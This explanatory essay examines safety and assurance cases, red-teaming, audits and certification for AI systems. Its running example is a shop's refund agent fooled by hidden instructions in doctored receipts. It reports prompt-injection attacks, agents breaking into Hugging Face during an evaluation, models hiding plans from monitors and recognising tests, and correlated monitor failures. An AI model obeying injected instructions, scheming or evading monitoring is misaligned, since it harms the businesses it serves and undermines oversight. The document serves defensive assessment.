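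The Google DeepMind paper distinguishes two kinds of case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to do the harm and so needs no special safeguards. Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a case based on safeguards. The shop could make something like an inability case if its agent had no payment tool, but the agent has one, so the shop has to argue from its controls.

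### The AI Security Institute's example

Clymer and colleagues worked through a case of the second kind, following the AI Security Institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards. They imagine a developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, give meaningful help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that with safeguards the assistant's expected harm stays below a threshold, *T*, which could be set in deaths per year or financial damage. If the developer's policy uses only terms like "high" or "medium" risk, the developer must first turn them into numbers.

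The evidence comes from red-teaming. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm they are worried about. Each member of the red team tries to get useful answers despite the safeguards, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each member's results form a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

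The developer tests some safeguards separately. If it kept banning the red team's accounts, the team would have less time to look for other weaknesses. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team helps estimate how long a ban would delay a real user. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours the red team worked.

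To convert hours into risk, the developer uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Its main idea is that people give up when something takes too long. Suppose 200 of the shop's customers a month would cheat if it took ten minutes, 20 if it took a day, and two if it took a week. If the red team needs about a day to produce a receipt that works, the shop should expect around 20 serious attempts a month. The real model compares how long an attempt takes with how long people are willing to spend, for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. The final estimate is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

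Three policies connect the estimate to decisions:

1. The developer does not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above *T*.
2. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, using whatever new methods become public.
3. The developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk exceeds *T*.

The third policy requires a forecast. The example assumes that the developer needs up to a month to correct a problem, a period that Clymer and colleagues say is an arbitrary placeholder. The developer must therefore act when the risk forecast for a month ahead gets close to *T*, even if today's risk is well below it. For example, if the risk could grow by half in a month, the developer has to act once it reaches two-thirds of *T*.

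The case depends on several assumptions:

- The assistant adds risk of this kind only by helping novices along one chosen route. (A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.)
- The test requests represent what those novices would ask for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product, and the latter stay in place.
- Members of the red team are on average more competent than the novices, with competitive resources and good incentives.
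- The model behaves in the evaluation as it does in use.
- The uplift model does not understate the risk.

The developer can check some of these assumptions, for instance by comparing the tested configuration with the released one. The last is much harder to check, because the uplift model relies partly on a survey of experts, who have to judge how many people would attempt something with little or no track record and how long they would persist. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate could be wrong by about as much, however good the red-teaming was. The first assumption also excludes skilled attackers from the case, so the developer would need a separate argument about them.

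Clymer and colleagues show what such a case would look like, but they give no measurements from a real product, so they have not shown that any assistant passes. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, calls the case one of several possible paths. Another is to make society more resilient, for example by better protecting critical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

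### An assurance case for the refund agent

The shop can write a much shorter case for the bank. The main claim in that case is that hidden instructions in customers' material will cost the shop less than $2,000 a month on average over the next six months.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an unjustified request on fewer than 1% of doctored receipts of known kinds | Two failures in 630 attempts; none in a replay of last month's 400 | The tests contained few long conversations | None yet; tests planned for next month |
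| Customers send at most 600 such receipts a month | A scan of attachments found 400 last month and never more than 520 | The scan can miss text inside photographs | Staff read a random sample of photographs |
| Each success costs at most $200 | The payment check passed every case; hourly planted refunds | The refunds team may approve a larger request without reading it | Planted requests that the team should reject |
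| The shop stops a new kind of receipt within three days | A nightly comparison of refunds with order prices; a drill that took two days | The comparison misses a refund that is unjustified but no larger than the order | None |

The argument connecting the rows is mostly arithmetic. For the known kinds, the loss is 600 receipts × 1% × $200, or $1,200 a month. The shop also allows for one new kind of receipt each month, arriving once a day and succeeding 81% of the time, the success rate of the best new attack in CAISI's tests. Over three days, that costs 3 × 0.81 × $200, or about $490. The total is about $1,690, which is below $2,000.

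If the true failure rate for known kinds were 2%, the total would be about $2,890 and the claim would be false, so the planned tests with long conversations are urgent. The third row still holds for a customer with ten accounts, because each success still costs at most $200. But he can send ten times as many receipts, so the second row has to account for the extra receipts.

The objection about the refunds team is common. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can continue in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly. An organisation chart that names an approver would therefore be poor evidence for the third row.

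The shop has no answer to the last objection. A hidden instruction might persuade the agent to refund the full $90 price of a lamp that the customer never sent back, and the nightly comparison would find nothing wrong. The shop should leave the objection in the case, where the bank can see it and ask how much it might cost. The case also doesn't cover the agent wrongly refusing refunds to honest customers, which would need a separate claim.

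### Two layers of protection

The shop could reduce the failure rate by adding a second model that reads each receipt and blocks the refund if it finds hidden instructions. Suppose the agent obeys 1% of doctored receipts, and the second model misses 1% of them. It is tempting to multiply and claim that both fail on only 0.01%. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(second model fails, given that the agent has failed)

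If the failures are independent, the last term is 1% and the product is 0.01%. With 400 doctored receipts a month, the shop would lose money to one receipt in about 25 months. If the second model misses every receipt that fools the agent, the last term is 100% and the product is 1%, the same as without the second model. The shop would then lose money to four receipts a month.

A shared cause of failure is easy to overlook. If both layers use the same model, the same wording may cause both to fail. If both get their text from the same attachment reader, one fault in it can affect both.

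Failures can coincide even when the layers share nothing. Suppose 98% of doctored receipts are crude and fool neither layer, while the other 2% are skilful and fool each layer half the time. Each layer then fails on 1% of all receipts. If the layers fail independently on skilful receipts, both fail on a quarter of them. That is 0.5% of all receipts, 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two failure rates. Since attacks nearly always vary in skill, an assessor should probably assume some dependence unless she has evidence against it.

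To get that evidence, the testers have to run both layers on the same receipts and count the double failures, rather than test each layer separately. Confirming a joint rate of 0.01% directly would take about 30,000 clean trials. It is easier to collect 100 varied receipts that fooled the agent and give them to the second model. If it catches all 100, it plausibly misses at most 3% of such receipts, and the joint rate is roughly 1% × 3%, or 0.03%. This works only if the 100 receipts resemble the ones that will fool the agent in future.

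An enforced control, such as comparing each refund with the order's price, helps more than a second model because it doesn't share the first model's vulnerability to clever wording.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection meant to limit the harm if any one of them fails. One layer is the model's own alignment, meaning it tries to do what people intend. Another is monitoring, which works better when a model writes down what it is planning. A model that schemes and keeps its plans out of its written reasoning would weaken both layers at once. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

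### When evidence expires

An assurance case holds, at best, for the system and environment it describes. When either changes, the shop needs to know which parts of the case no longer hold, but it doesn't need to discard the whole case.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, or new system instructions | The 630 attempts and the replay | The payment check's results |
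| A new attachment reader | The 630 attempts, the replay and the scan's counts | The payment check's results |
| New code or access rights in the payment tool | The payment check's results | The agent's test results |
| A new tool, such as gift cards | The $200 limit on each loss, and the tests of the whole agent | The payment check's results for ordinary refunds |
| A new country | The tests of receipts, if the language is new, and the boundary cases, if the currency is | Results for existing customers |
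| A new kind of attack | The estimate of how often customers' receipts succeed | The results for older kinds |

The last row doesn't depend on anything the shop does. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 references, finds that defences tuned to fixed attacks often get worse against attackers who adapt. A result about a behavioural control should therefore have an expiry date even if nobody changes the system. The shop could set that date from its own records. If a new kind of receipt has appeared about every three months, a six-month-old test is probably out of date.

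AI developers have tied retests to various events. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies typically called for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. According to *openai preparedness framework*, a forum post, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective training compute is roughly the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods. With a numerical trigger like this, nobody has to decide whether a change is "significant" while a deadline is approaching, but the trigger misses changes that need no extra computing, such as giving the model a new tool.

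The shop can also set a numerical trigger for live failures. If the agent's failure rate is 1%, it will fail on an average of four receipts in a month with 400 doctored ones, and on ten or more in less than 1% of such months. Ten failures in a month are therefore a good reason to reopen the case, but a single failure is not.

Not every change justifies 630 new attempts on the same day. If the failure rate has risen to 10%, a test with thirty varied receipts has about a 96% chance of revealing it, which makes it a useful first check. But thirty receipts are too few to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, so the shop should mark that claim as unsupported until it has run the full test. For agents with memory, Kasneci and Kasneci also want safety cases to report measurements over time under realistic conditions.

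### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most safety cases concern a product planned for release. In 2026, OpenAI began to apply the idea to training, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". When an alert reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

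OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

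The guidelines consist of technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports several of the technical measures. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which they stop. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can edit, which would make the test record more reliable. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

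The operational part is closer to the argument in an assurance case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a statement of the remaining risks, and audits. He calls it a good aspirational list that would be far ahead of present practice, but he doesn't think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems right structurally too, because a list of precautions shows what a company did, and somebody still has to argue that those precautions keep the risk below a stated level.

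By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced a safety case process and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development.

### Objections to safety cases

The defence standard's definition requires a safety case to be "compelling", and critics can reasonably worry that a skilful writer could produce a convincing case for a dangerous product. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, and they choose the claim, the evidence and which objections to mention.

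In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is a big improvement on asking an outsider for a general opinion, because each claim could turn out to be false.

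OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a removal affects its conclusions. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how far such restrictions make evidence less reliable, and readers of Apollo's reports will have to do the same. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

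Outsiders can't check some of the evidence that companies offer. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the perplexity figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so third parties can't verify them.

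Another reply is to include objections in the case itself, as the refund case does and as OpenAI's written dissents are supposed to do. This depends on people being willing to object. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had co-led its safety-cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism, and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Mediafax, OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures, and denies dismissing people for raising concerns. The researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Whoever is right, if employees are unsure what they may safely say, an empty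 "dissents" section is weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

Another criticism is that a safety case can look precise where nobody has measured anything. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that AI companies' safety policies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and that the limits of red-teaming made their risk assessments less valid. The same criticism would apply to the threshold *T* in the AI Security Institute's example until somebody justified it. thezvi also worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, presumably because the list will omit any risk nobody thought of.

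A written case can't fill these gaps, but it can make them easier to find. A reader of the refund case can replace 1% with 2% and see the claim fail, which they couldn't do if they were given only the word "safe".

The hardest assumptions to defend are those that nobody tests, such as that the model behaves in use as it did in the evaluation. Evidence gathered after release can help. If the refund case predicts less than $2,000 a month and the logs record $5,000, at least one row is wrong, and the shop can find out which by checking each figure against the records. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe would likewise keep updating its risk estimate for as long as the assistant is available.

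This works well for refunds because failures are frequent and cost little. The shop can learn from ten bad payments and carry on. The developer in the AI Security Institute's example is trying to prevent large-scale harm, so it can't wait for a few cases to check the experts' estimates. It can still learn from lesser signs, such as red-teamers needing less time than before, but those affect the final claim only through the uplift model, the part of the case with the least evidence.

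## Audits, certificates and laws that rely on test results

The bank may not want to read the shop's assurance case line by line, and would probably prefer a certificate from somebody who has already checked the agent. The shop can now buy one. How much the bank can learn about refunds from that certificate depends on what the certifier checked. The certifier may have tested a control, such as the payment check, or may only have confirmed that the shop follows a process, such as retesting after every update, or that it publishes certain information. A company could have excellent processes and complete disclosures and still have an agent that obeys half of all hidden instructions.

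### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission includes the text of that month's release of the standard, which has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

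Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and often some that it "may" have. Many of these are paperwork, such as naming the person who leads the response to a security breach. But six requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attacks (including prompt injection), harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, other risks on the company's own list, invented facts, and tool calls. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, the certificate lasts 12 months and the holder has to keep up the quarterly tests to retain it.

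A company can meet some of the other requirements without any test. One is to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, so describing the guardrails that the model's developer built may be enough.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes how a company gets certified, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

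1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent with attacks and other difficult cases.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The auditor mostly examines the organisation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of "operational controls", which covers governance, policies and processes. If the bank wants to know how often the agent obeyed a hidden instruction, it therefore needs AIUC's test results as well as the auditor's opinion.

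### One requirement from its wording to its evidence

The requirement closest to the shop's $200 rule is D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls". It requires companies to prevent tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope". Companies should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log everything. Human approval of sensitive operations is optional. Under a companion requirement, D004, third parties test the tool calls.

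In its submission, AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate how these requirements produce evidence. The shop could fill in the same steps for its payment check:

| Step | AIUC's illustration | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool | A customer gets more than $200 in 30 days without approval |
| Control objective | The agent uses only approved tools, within the limits assigned to it | The tool holds every refund that would take the total above $200 |
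| Evidence of the control | Tool permissions, transaction limits, records of calls and, if the company has chosen it, human approval | The tool's code and log, the limit and the list of approvers |
| Independent test | An assessor attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope | An assessor tries boundary amounts, split refunds and approvals by the wrong people |
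| Decision | The acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retests, remaining risk and conditions | The pass rule, the results and the open objections |

This is close to a control test because it has a named control, an expected behaviour and a place for a pass rule. AIUC leaves the final decision to the institution that uses the agent, which seems right because a bank and a flower shop can tolerate different losses.

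But the standard doesn't specify a pass rule, including how many attempts to make or what failure rate is tolerable. D004 requires the company to appoint qualified assessors, base the scope and methods on its own list of risks, and record the results and repairs. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of an earlier release, marks D004 as mandatory and describes the typical evidence as a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. An assessor could write such a report after 50 attempts or 5,000. If the attempts were independent and the assessor saw no failures, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% after 50 attempts and up to 0.06% after 5,000.

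AIUC may well run a large number of attempts. The notes to the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and Schellman, mention thousands of simulated attacks and claim that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". If a single failure were disqualifying, very few agents would pass, because even an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. AIUC presumably tolerates some failures, and a buyer needs to know how many. A buyer also needs to know how many attempts test each risk, because 3,000 attacks might include only 40 that concern refunds.

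Because human approval is optional, a company could meet D003 with a cap of $5,000 per refund and nobody approving refunds below it. AIUC could hardly prescribe one cap for every business, but the bank cannot learn the shop's refund limit from an AIUC-1 certificate.

Periodic tests also miss changes made between them. If the shop installs a new model the day after a quarterly test, about 1,200 doctored receipts could arrive before the next test. AIUC-1 partly covers this by requiring internal tests before the company deploys any change that needs formal approval, but the company itself documents which changes need it. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a much fuller list of changes that should trigger a reassessment, and that list includes most of the changes on the shop's own list.

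AIUC also sensibly recommends that assessors rely more on records of what the agent did, such as its tool calls, permissions and approvals, than on the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Objections to the certificate

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser sees the certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he has several objections to how the scheme works.

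One concerns scope. He points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The shop could certify an agent that answers questions about deliveries, then display the certificate beside the agent that pays refunds. *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* is a sales-coaching product's entry in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product", so the certificate shouldn't extend to a vendor's other agents. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but no rule requires them to.

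AIUC has proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, along with a separate definition of the whole "agentic system", including its tools, permissions and human oversight. It also told the board that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. So even if the shop's model had its own certificate, the shop would still have to test the refund agent.

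Zeltser objects that vendors choose their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a firm known for failing vendors in audits may attract few clients. He has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits damage the credibility of SOC 2, an older type of report on the controls of companies that provide services. AIUC's own tests reduce this problem because a lenient auditor can't change the result of an attack, but the auditor still judges the policies, the access rights and the approval process.

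AIUC has the more serious conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps companies close their gaps before testing whether they are closed. Schellman emphasises that it doesn't give advice itself, which is a good rule for an assessor.

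### Whether insurance corrects the incentive

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business, which gives them a reason to be strict ("skin in the game", in the podcast notes). This is a real argument, because an ordinary certifier loses little when a client's product fails, but its strength depends on who pays the claims.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC earns commission on an insurance carrier's policies. Suppose the shop pays a $20,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $3,000. If the agent then causes a $500,000 loss, the carrier pays, and AIUC is affected only indirectly, because the carrier might stop working with it after enough bad claims. That risk gives AIUC a reason to care about its reputation over several years, but until then it earns money on each policy it helps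 to sell.

Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would have slightly different interests from the bank's, because it could accept an agent with a high failure rate if the premium were high enough. It would also have no financial reason to look for harm that the policy doesn't cover, which might include honest customers not getting their refunds.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and also warns that certifiers like itself can create "correlated false confidence" if a few assurance providers or test methods dominate. For instance, if AIUC's test set lacks instructions hidden in photographs, every agent it certifies may have the same untested weakness, and a bank with twenty certified suppliers would have much less protection than it thought.

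### Who checks the auditors

Zeltser also objects that AIUC itself accredits the firms that issue AIUC-1 certificates. For most established certificates, an outside body does this.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use of AI. Firms that certify companies against it must meet another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, and national accreditation bodies check whether they do. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) for part of this check. The certification firm lists its documents against each requirement, and the board's assessors complete the review. BSI has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three such bodies, but when it audits against AIUC-1, it relies on AIUC's authority.

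AIUC makes some effort to check auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, which generally means an audit that the accrediting body observes. This tests how the firm works as well as its documents. But AIUC has an interest in having enough auditors to serve its customers, and no outside body reviews its choices.

However, despite its weaker accreditation, the AIUC-1 test report is more relevant than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the bank's question about refunds. Suppose the shop's procedure requires a test after every model update and a manager's signature on the result. The engineers test the agent in June, it obeys 8% of hidden instructions, and the manager signs a form accepting the risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could still find that the management system worked as intended. Schellman and Zeltser both regard the two certificates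 as complementary, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering the organisation and AIUC-1 covering the agent.

### NIST's planned control overlays

NIST is developing control overlays for AI that might eventually give assessors a public alternative. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems in general, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's page, lists five planned uses: generative AI such as language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

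NIST originally called the project COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It became COSIS on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's earlier documents keep the old name, so a search for the project's documents needs to include both names.

The project page lists no finished overlay. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline's content in two later reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The project page does not list even an outline of the overlay for single agents, which would apply to the shop.

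When it does appear, an assessor could use the method in NIST's existing assessment guides to turn each control into determination statements. That would tie tests to controls more closely than AIUC-1 does. The guides set no minimum number of trials, so the assessor would still have to decide how many doctored receipts to try. The overlays also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A $180 refund on a $20 order fits that focus only loosely, so the shop would probably have to write its own determination statement.

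### Illinois and the audit of frontier developers

The bank can choose whether to ask for a certificate, but Illinois will soon require some AI developers to be audited. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law applies to developers of the most advanced models, and its strictest duties are for "large frontier developers". The shop isn't a large frontier developer, though it may buy its model from one.

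LegiScan's *IL SB0315* reproduces a summary of the bill. Its main duties for large developers ask for different things:

| Duty | What an outsider can check | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, carry out and annually update a framework for catastrophic risk, covering mitigations, cybersecurity, governance and outside evaluations | Whether the framework covers these subjects and whether the developer follows it | Disclosure and process |
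| Publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Whether the report appeared in time with the required contents | Disclosure |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Whether the developer reported the incidents it knew about | Disclosure |
| Have an independent third party conduct an annual audit | Whether the developer complied with the Act | Process |

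Illinois's frontier AI law requires an independent audit, which the existing California and New York laws do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers only the developer's compliance with the Act and its "internal controls for compliance". These controls are measures that keep the company to its obligations, such as a rule that nobody can release a model until the safety team has signed the report. An auditor can test them like any other control, but they are different from the safeguards that stop a user from getting dangerous help from the model.

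Whether the audit covers those safeguards depends largely on the developer's framework. Suppose developer A promises that outside experts will attack its safeguards for 500 hours before each release, and that it will not release the model if any of them gets usable instructions for a weapon. The auditor can count the hours, read the transcripts and check whether A kept its promise. If developer B promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor can confirm that B ran tests and considered them appropriate. Both developers may pass their audits, though only A's would reveal much about a safeguard.

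This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a precise promise is easier to break and the Act carries civil penalties. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, since critics can compare the two and ask developer B what "appropriate" means. A state that wanted a stronger check could require each framework to include a pass rule for each safeguard, while leaving the choice of rule to the developer.

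### Independence, access and expertise under the Act

The Act deals with several of the problems that Zeltser sees in private certification. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The official summary also lists rules on access and record-keeping. Carahsoft, a software reseller, says in its summary that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

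The developer still hires the auditor, so a rule against owning the developer's shares does not remove the auditor's interest in winning next year's contract. A regulator could remove that interest by assigning auditors or limiting how many years one firm may serve. Redactions limit what the public can learn, as does exempting some of the information from the state's freedom of information law. Some redaction is unavoidable because a full account of how the experts got past a safeguard would help attackers.

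The Act also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting them, update the employee who made the report monthly and give directors a summary every quarter. An auditor who reads those summaries may learn about a skipped test that the official records don't mention.

The biggest difficulty may be a lack of expertise. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, which has had such standards for decades. Nobody has comparable standards for testing whether a model's safeguards work. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build the expertise that the law requires. A year and a half is enough to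 train people in an existing method, but agreeing on a method may take longer.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do so when a provider's documents aren't enough to establish whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an API and, if necessary, to source code. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But Article 92 neither requires the Commission to test models nor specifies any particular test.

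### Whether the science is ready for certification

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, considered the science of testing AI systems too young for certification. The *AI Certification Working Group Report* (2024), from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, however, argued that AI needed an effective certification system and that important parts of one, including trusted certification bodies, already existed. It listed three gaps: doubts about whether the coming standards were ready, little sign of demand, and very little investment.

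Demand has since grown. Buyers ask vendors how they control their agents, and guests on the AIUC-1 podcast claim that the AIUC-1 audit report, which is about 100 pages long, replaces roughly 70% of the usual questionnaire exchange. Auditors have entered the market, ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditation bodies a basis for checking certifiers, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. None of this resolves the institute's scientific objection, because people can want certificates and firms can supply them before anyone knows how to measure the property being certified.

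Some of the science has also improved, notably through OpenAI's replays of real conversations and NIST's work on statistics. But models have become better at recognising tests, so a good result is harder to interpret than it was in 2024.

The institute's caution still seems right for certifying a model or an agent as "safe", but it is too strict for narrower claims. An assessor could certify today that the payment tool's code holds refunds above $200, because the method for checking that is old and reliable. She could also certify that the agent obeyed two of 630 hidden instructions of listed kinds in a given week. Nobody can currently justify a certificate for "resistance to prompt injection" that omits the rate, the kinds of attack and the date.

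If the shop shows the bank an AIUC-1 certificate, the bank should ask for the details behind it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The bank should also ask how many of the attacks tried to obtain a refund, how many succeeded, and how many successes the shop and AIUC had agreed beforehand to tolerate.
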